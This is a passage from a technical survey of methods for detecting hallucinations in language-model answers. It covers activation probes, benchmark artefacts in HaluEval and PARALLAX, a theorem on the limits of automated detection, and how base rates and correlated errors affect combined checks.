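| Hedging word | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Different question (irrelevance) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Inconsistent repetition (incoherence) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three measures were much better at detecting an irrelevant answer than a wrong one. Matrix entropy detected incoherent answers perfectly, but the hidden score nearly always rated the incoherent answer as safer than the correct one. Length may explain part of this difference, because repetition makes an answer longer and matrix entropy, unlike the other two measures, isn't divided by the number of tokens. On the multiplication questions, matrix entropy behaved like a measure of length, with an AUROC of 0.99 for the repeated answers and 0.00 for the shortened ones.

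Mixing subjects caused much of the trouble with wrong numbers. On multiplication alone, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.92, but the typical score differed so much between subjects that it hid the difference between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with six copies in which they had changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. If *f* is the original score, and *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores, the corrected score is

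$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s}$$

For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. But the method requires knowing which word to change and what to replace it with, which is much easier for a product of two numbers than for an explanation of how vaccines work.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

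Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token for likely error while the model is still writing. They asked models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The score for a name, date or citation is the highest among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

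They tested a linear probe and a version that also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including those for semantic entropy adapted to long answers.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
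| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These probes transferred far better than the ones Dubanowska's group tested, judging by the medical and maths tests, which weren't part of the training data. One reason may be the wide range of subjects in the training set, which had about 25,000 answers from five models. Long answers also seem to be better training material than trivia. Probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 behind on long answers, while those trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on trivia.

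When the researchers planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia, their labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The process also counted an entity as hallucinated if the search didn't find enough information, so a probe might partly learn to recognise obscure names.

Even the better probe caught only 72% of the invented entities in long factual answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the real ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, it would flag 72 of those and 90 real ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. It can also miss errors in which every name is real, such as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911".

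Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score was too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They don't consider the method reliable enough for real products yet.

### Adding trainable inputs

A linear probe can only use the activations the model already produces. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, insert a few extra vectors into the input, usually before the text. The model processes them like words, though they don't correspond to real ones. The vectors are trained together with the probe, while the model stays unchanged, so they can lead the model to produce activations that are more useful for detection.

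They tested the method on three sizes of Qwen3 with trivia, school maths and medical exam questions. It beat a linear probe in eight of the nine combinations of model size and question type. With the largest model, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia, from 0.704 to 0.783 on maths and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical questions. The drawback is the training time, which was about 27 hours on a powerful graphics processor for the largest model on the maths questions.

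The extra vectors didn't make detection reliable on new datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, this time with Gemma 3 12B. The AUROC was 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medical questions and 0.52 on maths. A plain linear probe did better on maths (0.57).

In another test, the probes used only the question, before the model had answered. In eight of the nine combinations, they still beat a linear probe that had access to the answer. But a score based only on the question can't distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question.

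### Probing a model that did not write the answer

Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 don't release the models' activations, so Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, run the source document, the question and the finished answer through a separate open model, which they call the observer. They average the observer's activations over the tokens of the answer, compress the result to 512 numbers and apply a linear probe. They present this use of a separate model as new, although Obeso's group and Mrykhin and Malykh had already tested probes on answers written by models other than the one being probed.

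Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 RAGTruth answers to train probes on the activations of four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether the source supported the answer gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers tried just one prompt. In a smaller experiment, averaging activations over the answer worked much better than using a single token near its end, and a middle layer outperformed the last one by 0.05 to 0.08.

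The researchers checked several of the shortcuts that had inflated earlier results. The best observer's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared only answers of similar length. It averaged 0.859 when they scored each task separately and 0.857 when they scored each writing model separately. Neither breakdown removes both shortcuts, because answers to the same task still came from models with very different hallucination rates, and answers by the same model still came from different tasks. Leaving one writing model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

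On HaluEval, which the probes weren't trained on, the AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The weak result for summaries is surprising because RAGTruth contains summaries too.

A grounding probe tests faithfulness, not factuality, because its training labels record whether the source document supports the answer. It also doesn't measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer. If two chatbots produce the same sentence, one with high confidence and the other with low confidence, the observer receives identical text, so the probe gives identical scores.

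### Truth, confidence or wording

A successful probe may be detecting whether a statement is true, how confident the model is, or a feature of the text that happens to correlate with the labels. Ordinary tests can't distinguish between these, because models tend to be more confident about true answers.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary answers, fix its weights, and test it on statements for which the explanations predict different results. The researcher could sample repeated answers to find which statements the model is confident about, and check outside sources to find which are true. Each statement would also need a second version that changes only the detail that makes it true or false, such as "1648" to "1658", so that wording and format stay almost the same.

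| Test statement | If the probe detects truth | If it detects confidence | If it detects wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the model always gives it | Pass | Pass | Same as its partner |
| True, but the model's answers vary | Pass | Flag | Same as its partner |
| False, but the model always gives it | Flag | Pass | Same as its partner |
| False, and the model's answers vary | Flag | Flag | Same as its partner |

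Negated and reworded versions would make the test harder. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses reworded statements this way and argues in its subtitle that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

The existing experiments cover parts of this design. The business-description rule and the negation test show that some probes depended heavily on the form of the text. Probes that work before the model has answered are plausibly detecting its confidence, though they may also respond to the subject or difficulty of the question.

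Tests across models are harder to interpret. Obeso and colleagues found that probes usually did almost as well on another model's answers as on their own model's, with a difference of 0.02 to 0.04. Most of their success therefore can't be explained by private uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. The probes might use facts learned by the model that reads the answer, that model's own uncertainty about the text, or cues in the writing. Probes on larger models did better, as expected if knowledge matters, but in Obeso's experiment those probes also had more trainable parameters.

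The most revealing test cases are false statements that the model gives every time. A probe could catch one if the model had also learned the correct fact and its activations reflected the conflict. But if the model has learned only that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, its activations contain no evidence against the claim, and the probe can detect only how the sentence is written.

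## Testing a detector before trusting its score

A probe, or any other detector trained on labelled answers, can score well just by recognising how a sentence is written. Nine checks expose this fault and several others. Those that take the least work come first, because a detector that fails one may not be worth testing further.

1. Compare the detector's accuracy with the majority baseline. This exposes a detector that gives nearly every answer the same label, as the one with 220 style features probably did.
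2. Rank the answers by length alone. This exposes a test in which false answers are simply longer or shorter than true ones. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, ran this check on HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 answers with labels for whether a given text supports them. Length had an AUROC of 0.720 on the whole collection and 0.970 on the 10,000 answers that came from HaluEval.
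3. Train a simple classifier on the words of the answers, without the question, the source or the model's activations. This exposes telltale phrasing that a length check would miss. Volodichev and colleagues used TF–IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones, and reached 0.84 on HaluBench. A probe that scores no higher on the same answers gives no evidence that activations help.
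4. Have people check a random sample of the labels. This exposes mistakes by the grader, such as the ROUGE-L rule's rejection of long correct answers. It also shows how high an honest score can be. If a share *ε* of the labels is wrong at random and the two labels are equally common, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − *ε*. With 10% wrong labels, a score of 0.95 suggests that the detector has learned to predict the labelling mistakes too.
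5. Keep all the answers to one question together, either in the training set or in the test set. This exposes memorisation. RAGTruth has six answers to each input, so a detector could learn in training that a certain document causes errors and then recognise the document in the test.
6. Leave a whole subject or type of task out of the training set. This exposes a detector that has only learned where errors are common, like the rule that flags every business description in RAGTruth.
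7. Leave all the answers by one model out of the training set. This exposes a detector that recognises which model wrote an answer and relies on that model's usual error rate.
8. Test the detector on answers that models wrote freely, instead of true and false answers that came with the benchmark. This exposes a detector that relies on how the benchmark's builders worded the two kinds of answer. The questions can stay the same. For *CHORD*, researchers gave models HaluEval's questions and passages but hid the supplied false answers, which they kept only to help label what the models wrote.
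9. Compute a confidence interval. This exposes scores that could be due to luck.

Luck matters because many test sets are small. If a detector guesses on *m* false and *n* true answers, the standard error of its AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 50 true and 50 false answers, the AUROC of a detector that guesses has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it will usually fall between 0.39 and 0.61. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many answers.

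The bootstrap is a common way to compute a confidence interval for a score above chance. The researcher draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and computes the AUROC again. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test has several answers to each question, the researcher should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question are often right or wrong together. The interval doesn't correct for trying many settings and reporting the best one, so the researcher should use separate data to choose settings such as a probe's layer.

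### Surface artefacts in HaluEval

A surface artefact is a difference in wording between true and false test items that comes from how the test was built. *HaluEval* (2023) generated false answers automatically and used ChatGPT to choose the most plausible and difficult ones. This makes the false answers harder to recognise by their content, but it doesn't make them match the right answers in length or phrasing.

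In May 2026, Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech published *PARALLAX*, a study of how much such artefacts inflate detectors' scores. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six test sets. The study ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B, and ran four on each of the other 11 models, using two of the test sets.

Four of the sets come with a true and a false answer to each question: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. The researchers put both answers in the prompt. They call the other two sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live", meaning a model wrote each answer freely and the label was added later.

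The paper's text control measures how similar the wording of the false answer is to that of the reference answer, without using anything from inside the model. The paper also introduces a probe, DRIFT, which averages the activations over an answer's tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. For each pair of layers, it gives a linear classifier the difference between the two averages, the distance between them, and a measure of the angle between them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier receives 49,164 numbers per answer.

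The table shows AUROCs for the text control and four of the methods with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test set | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
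| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

On HaluEval, text similarity alone did slightly better than DRIFT. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval to 0.62 on answers that the model wrote itself, where chance is 0.5. Some of the drop may have other causes, since a model's own mistakes differ from the ones ChatGPT selected and the new answers needed new labels. The lower score is still the relevant one, because a detector in real use has to work on a model's own mistakes.

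Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark construction explains much of the reported progress, and that most methods perform near chance once its effect is removed. They name two exceptions, DRIFT and SAPLMA, which are probes trained on labelled answers. Averaged over the 12 models, DRIFT scored 0.67 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, and SAPLMA scored 0.71 and 0.88. A simpler version of DRIFT, which joins the layers' activations without taking differences between them, averaged 0.72 and 0.88, so taking differences doesn't seem to help.

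A month later, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reported AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval for linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These scores are consistent with DRIFT's fall to 0.62, because Aiersilan also used the answers supplied with HaluEval. But they conflict with the 0.54 for SAPLMA, which is the same kind of probe. The prompts may explain that gap, since Aiersilan gave the model one answer at a time, while *PARALLAX* put both answers in the prompt.

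Aiersilan compared the probes with three other kinds of detector but not with answer length or a text-only classifier. Length alone reached 0.970 on the HaluEval answers in HaluBench, so wording could account for nearly all of the 0.998. A difference in length could also explain why a measure of how widely the last token spreads its attention scored 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval in the model's first block, which has done very little processing. Aiersilan suggests instead that attention narrows when the supplied passage supports the answer.

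Aiersilan's training and test data may also have overlapped. Each dataset had 400 items, with 70% used for training and 20% for testing. The split kept the labels balanced, but if it didn't also keep each question's two answers together, then for about 70% of the HaluEval test answers, the other answer to the same question was in the training data. Another dataset, on which the probes scored up to 1.00, has 400 items about capitals, chemical symbols, books and planets, built from only 78 facts. A random split would put many of those facts in both the training and test data.

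Methods based on repeated answers reached an AUROC of at most 0.541 in Aiersilan's experiments, but this is weak evidence of how well they work. Like semantic entropy, they scored the question, while the true-or-false label applied to one of the benchmark's answers. With one true and one false answer per question, the AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and expects such methods to do better on answers the model writes itself.

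### Problems with PARALLAX

*PARALLAX* is a preprint, and some of its results conflict with each other.

| Result | Value | Value elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Range of all methods on RAGTruth | 0.43–0.57 in the text | 0.39 and 0.78 for two methods in the results table |
| Text control on HaluBench | About 0.50 in a figure | 0.77 in the results table |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 in the results table | 0.91 in a table of extra checks, 0.64 in a table on transfer between test sets |
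| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 in the results table | 0.89 and 0.40 in the same two tables |

The 0.78 on RAGTruth comes from a probe trained on how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. This score is especially important because, according to the paper, no method on RAGTruth was significantly better than chance.

The text control can't serve as a detector, because it needs the reference answer, and anyone who has that can check the model's answer directly. The published formula also can't have produced the reported AUROC of 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It compares the false answer with the reference, which gives one number per question. Each of the 817 questions used here has one true and one false answer, so both answers would get the same number and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. If the researchers instead compared each answer with the reference, a true answer identical to the reference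 would automatically get the highest possible similarity, and a high AUROC would reveal little about wording. The case against HaluEval doesn't depend on this control, however, because the length and word-count baselines of Volodichev and colleagues use only the answer and still score well.

The good results on HaluBench are less secure. About two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so a random sample of 500 answers, as used in *PARALLAX*, would contain roughly 335 with HaluEval's surface artefacts. Those answers aren't "live" in the researchers' sense. DRIFT scored 0.91, while word counts reached 0.84 on the full collection, but the two figures come from different samples, and the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between 0.91 and chance. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also did better on HaluBench (0.725) than on any other set, as expected if the two share material.

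The RAGTruth result has a different problem. Niu and colleagues had people label answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 chat models, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu used those answers, the activations came from Llama 3.3 70B processing other models' text, so the result can't show whether a model's activations reveal its own errors. If they had Llama write new answers instead, RAGTruth's human labels wouldn't apply.

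Reading another model's answers can work, since the observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues did well on RAGTruth. But those probes were trained on about 15,000 answers, while *PARALLAX* used 400 for training and 100 for testing. On 100 answers, a detector that guesses would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, so most of the paper's RAGTruth scores could reflect either chance or a modest real ability. They don't support the paper's description of RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations.

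The confidence intervals are too narrow for the small test sets. DRIFT's published interval on HaluBench is 0.889 to 0.938, but with 100 test answers it should be about twice as wide. The published width is what I would expect from all 500 answers. The paper also treats a lead of less than 0.05 over the text control as a sign of an artefact, but counts DRIFT's result on TruthfulQA as real with a lead of only 0.04.

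The probe based on variation in activations had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to popular myths, which a model repeats with little variation. Another possible explanation is a split that puts one of a question's paired answers in the training set and the other in the test set. If the sampled answers depend only on the question, the true and the false answer have identical features. A classifier trained on one will then tend to give the other the same label, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5 even if myths have no effect.

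### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be ranked

Even a carefully measured score applies only to the test that produced it. In *Mycelium* (October 2026), Belikova and Rykov treat each score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, and describe three ways benchmarks differ.

The errors in test datasets can have different origins. RAGTruth contains mistakes that models made while doing ordinary tasks. PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer its questions so that models make more mistakes, and HaluEval-Wild selects user questions that are likely to cause them. HaluEval's false answers are synthetic. A detector may do well on one kind of error but miss the others.

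Benchmarks also differ in what counts as an error. FActScore gives the same label to statements that contradict the source and statements that the source doesn't mention, while RAGTruth labels them separately. A benchmark may label whole answers, claims or spans, and a detector's output often has to be converted to match. A developer who tests a claim-level detector on whole answers has to decide how many unsupported claims make an answer false, and that decision affects the score.

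Scores for spans vary even when the answer and the prediction stay the same. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, named entities or sentences, and on the scoring rule used for each.

Suppose, for example, that an answer contains the sentence "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911". The detector marks "1911", while the annotator marks "in Physics in 1911". If the two spans must match exactly, the detector scores 0. If the rule counts characters, precision is 1 because all 4 characters the detector marked are in the annotator's span, and recall is 4/18 because that span has 18 characters, so F1 is 0.36. If the detector only has to find the right sentence, it scores 1.

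People disagree about boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps each annotator's marks separately. They treated each annotator's marks in turn as the prediction and the other annotators' marks as the reference. They built the reference in two ways, from the characters most of the others had marked and from those at least one had marked.

| Scoring rule | Marked by most of the others | Marked by at least one other |
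|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The last rule, which Belikova and Rykov propose, accepts any predicted span that lies entirely inside a reference span. The wider reference raises this score but lowers the other two, although the annotators' marks are the same. Predicting one character inside each reference span scores a perfect 1.00 while covering only 3.1% of the characters, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting this score with a measure of overlap.

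For these reasons, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on HaluEval isn't necessarily better than one with 0.75 on RAGTruth. Comparing them requires running both on the same answers, with the same labels and scoring rule.

### A theorem about automated detection

These checks measure how well an existing detector works. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfect detector can exist.

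The mathematical model starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements that would be true in it. One of them, *K*, is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. *G* is the set of all statements the language model can produce. The language model hallucinates if *G* contains any statement outside *K* (*G* ⊄ *K*).

The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list and whether the model can produce it. After each example, it classifies the model as hallucinating or not. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its classifications are right. It has unlimited computing power and time, and the examples contain no mistakes.

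Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a given list of worlds if and only if a program could identify the actual world from the same examples. Mathematicians have studied this second problem, called language identification, since the 1960s.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. A program that has identified *K* can go through all possible statements and check whether the model produces any that aren't in *K*, and it will eventually find one if one exists.

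The other direction uses a perfect detector to identify *K*. The program rules out a world that lacks some true statement when that statement appears among the examples. Correct examples can't rule out a world that contains every true statement and some false ones, such as a world just like ours except that cracking your knuckles also causes arthritis. To rule out these worlds, the program can treat each remaining world as if it were a language model's output and run the detector on it. The detector eventually flags every world with extra false statements, so the first unflagged world left on the list is the actual one.

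In 1980, Dana Angluin showed when identification is possible. Each world needs a finite set of its statements that no smaller world on the list contains in full. Once those statements have appeared, the program can rule out the smaller worlds. Karbasi and colleagues call the theorem largely negative because few lists meet this condition.

A small example shows how detection can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model can produce all of them. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on, and in one further world all the statements are true. The detector is shown only statements that are true in the actual world. It first sees statement 1 repeatedly. This fits world 1, in which the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report hallucination. Statement 2 is then added, and both are repeated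 until the detector reports hallucination again. Then statement 3 is added, and the process continues forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has reported hallucination infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right verdict.

Karbasi and colleagues are wrong to claim that no detector can succeed in the paper's own example, where the statements are whole numbers and each world contains the multiples of one number. A detector can succeed by taking the greatest common divisor of all the examples so far. If the actual world is the even numbers and the examples are 4, 8 and 6, the result is 4, then 4, then 2, and it can never change again. This works for the multiples of any number, since that number itself must eventually appear. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but the method's success shows that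 the existence of larger worlds isn't enough to make detection impossible.

With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every list of worlds. Suppose the detector eventually sees every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. It can keep checking whether the model produces any of the statements labelled false so far. If so, it classifies the model as hallucinating, and otherwise as not hallucinating. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement will eventually appear, and the verdict will be right from then on. If it can't, the verdict is right from the start. The method works because false labels rule out the larger worlds that correct examples alone can't rule out.

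The positive result is limited because the method only looks up labelled statements. A real detector's main task is to judge statements it hasn't seen labelled. Finding no match in a million labelled statements doesn't rule out a match on the next one. The labels also have to be correct. If a true statement is labelled "false" and the model can produce it, the method will always report that the model produces false statements. Karbasi and colleagues list as open questions how wrong labels affect the method and how many labelled errors it needs.

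The negative result doesn't rule out useful detectors either. It applies to judging everything a model can produce, whereas a user usually wants to check one answer. For a single statement, a detector can use the label "false" until the statement appears among the true examples, then switch to "true". This method is eventually right for any list of worlds, but it is useless in practice because it labels every true statement false until that statement appears in the examples. A real detector can also be useful despite some mistakes, and it may have a source document or search results that directly contradict a false claim.

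Karbasi and colleagues argue that their results explain why human feedback is so important for reducing hallucinations. Their theorem gives a reason to train on labelled errors as well as correct text, but probes such as SAPLMA and the detectors trained on RAGTruth already use both. The theorem doesn't apply directly to semantic entropy, because it doesn't account for how much a model's answers vary.

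## Choosing and combining methods

The right detector depends on what someone will do with its output. An editor may want to know which answers to check first. A company may want to block false answers before users see them, or correct the false claims in them. A researcher may only want to know how often a model is wrong.

To rank answers for review, a detector needs a good AUROC but no particular threshold, so token probabilities or semantic entropy can be enough.

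Blocking answers requires a threshold, and whoever sets it has to decide how many true answers they are willing to block for each false one they catch. That number depends on how common false answers are.

Correcting a claim requires a detector that works on single claims and a source that gives the right information. Semantic entropy can show that a model's answers vary between 1811 and 1813, but not which year is right. Automatic corrections can also do harm. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 44 such cases. In 20 of them, a second judge would not have flagged the claim, so a better check could have prevented some of the harm.

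Estimating a model's error rate requires a sample of answers labelled by people, because the detector makes mistakes, but it doesn't require identifying every false answer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Delay | What a flag means | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features or length | The answer's text | Almost none | Almost none | The answer is written like false answers seen before | Errors that don't change the style |
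| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Almost none | Almost none | The model gave its own words low probabilities | Confident errors |
| Repeated answers | Permission to ask the model again | About ten more answers | Seconds | The model's answers differ in meaning | Errors the model repeats |
| Probe | A running copy of a model | Low, after training | Almost none | The activations resemble those for false answers in training | Unfamiliar subjects and datasets |
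| Grading model without sources | The question and answer | One model call | Seconds | The grader rates the answer as false | Errors the grader shares |
| Document check | The answer and a document | Low with a small checker, much higher with a large one | Usually short | The document doesn't support a claim | Errors and gaps in the document |
| Search-based check | The answer and a search service | High | Seconds to minutes | The search results contradict a claim or don't support it | Obscure facts and widely copied errors |

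The fastest methods are usually the least accurate. According to *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), a score based only on the text takes less than a millisecond and has an AUROC of about 0.58, while methods that sample repeated answers take several seconds and reach about 0.75. Speed also depends on the implementation. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut VeriScore's average time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running its steps in parallel.

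### Base rates and a second check

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 5% of them are false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers and clears 80% of the true ones. It flags 40 of the 50 false answers, but also 190 of the 950 true ones. Only 40 of its 230 flags are correct, a precision of 17%.

In general, let *π* be the base rate, meaning the share of answers that are false. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity (another name for recall) and *c* its specificity, the share of true answers it clears. Then

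$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

The same detector would have a precision of 63% if 30% of the answers were false, but only 4% if 1% were false. A detector that works well on a benchmark where half the answers are false can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a product whose answers are rarely false.

One remedy is to send the 230 flagged answers to a slower source check. If that check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it correctly keeps 36 of the 40 false answers flagged and wrongly keeps 9 or 10 of the 190 true ones, so about 45 flags remain.

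| Method | Source checks needed | Answers flagged | False answers among them | Precision | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 0 | 230 | 40 | 17% | 10 |
| Source check alone | 1,000 | About 93 | 45 | 49% | 5 |
| First detector, then source check | 230 | About 45 | 36 | 79% | 14 |

The sequence has the best precision and needs less than a quarter of the source checks, but it misses 14 of the 50 false answers. The first detector misses ten, and the source check misses another four. The sequence may be acceptable for blocking answers on a general chatbot, where false alarms annoy users, but it would be a poor choice for answers about drug doses.

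### When two checks make the same mistakes

The 79% figure assumes that the two checks err independently. The source check must be no more likely to reject a true answer, or to miss a false one, when the first detector has flagged that answer.

Suppose instead that the two methods tend to wrongly flag the same true answers. The source check would wrongly reject about 48 of the 950 true answers. If all 48 were among the 190 that the first detector flagged, about 84 flags would remain and precision would be 43%. This overlap could happen with obscure facts, because the model's answers tend to vary and a search often finds nothing.

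This sequence does no worse when both checks miss the same false answers, because answers that the first detector clears never reach the source check. The overlap matters if the rule is to flag an answer when *either* check does. That rule would miss only one of the 50 false answers if the checks erred independently, but five if the first detector also missed every false answer that the source check missed.

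The study of cardiology answers measured this dependence. People audited the claims that an automatic checker had flagged and found 284 real hallucinations and 235 false alarms. A second language-model judge confirmed 234 of the real hallucinations but repeated 113 of the false alarms, or 48%. By contrast, it disputed only 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted. If the source check in the example behaved like this judge, about 33 false answers and 91 true ones would remain flagged, and precision would rise only from 17% to 27%.

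Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert the average correlation *ρ* between the errors of *n* judges into an effective number of judges:

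$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models provided more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% versus 93.3%). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

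Shared errors limit how much accuracy a sequence of methods can gain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) paired cheap classifiers with language-model judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. When one classifier was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. Sending only the classifiers' uncertain cases to a judge saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels.

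These last three studies didn't test hallucination flags, and a style score and a document check probably share fewer errors than two language models do. Running both checks on the same labelled answers and counting their shared errors would test this.

### Estimating how often a model is wrong

The 230 flags in the example would suggest an error rate of 23%, although the true rate is 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction. If a share *p* of all answers is flagged, then *p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*), since flags come from both false and true answers. Solving for the error rate gives

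$$\pi=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.23+0.80-1}{0.80+0.80-1}=0.05$$

The formula recovers the right answer, but small errors in the specificity change its result a lot. A specificity estimate of 78% instead of 80% would give 1.7%, and one of 82% would give 8.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* is close to 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore adds a confidence interval.

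Suppose people label 200 random answers to estimate *s* and *c*. The corrected error rate would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, while counting the false answers among those 200 would give a standard error of 1.5 points. With a detector this weak, the labels alone therefore give a more precise estimate than the correction does.

A better option is to start from the share of false answers in the labelled sample and use the detector to adjust it slightly. Suppose 6% of the labelled answers are false, and the detector flags 25% of the labelled answers but 23% of all answers. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many false answers, so the researcher subtracts a fraction of the two-point difference from the 6%. A fraction of 0.15 would lower the estimate to 5.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method of this kind that chooses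 the fraction that most reduces the estimate's variance.

A low flag rate isn't reassuring if the detector has poor recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught roughly a fifth of the types of fault in a company's automated agents. With that recall, a flag rate of 10% could mean a true fault rate between 29% and 56%, though the paper gives this range only as an illustration. A flag rate of zero would be even less informative, since a judge that can't recognise a fault never flags it, however common it is.

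### Combining scores

Running checks in sequence saves money because few answers reach the expensive checks. If the first check costs *c*<sub>1</sub> and passes a share *β* of the answers to a second check that costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, the average cost per answer is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *βc*<sub>2</sub>. In the example, *β* is 0.23. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), running detectors in sequence cost about 28% less than running them all on every question.

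Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, used two thresholds instead of one. They sampled ten answers from a model and measured how much the answers disagreed. They cleared the answer if disagreement was below the lower threshold and flagged it if disagreement was above the upper one. They sampled answers from a second model and compared the two sets only if disagreement fell between the thresholds.

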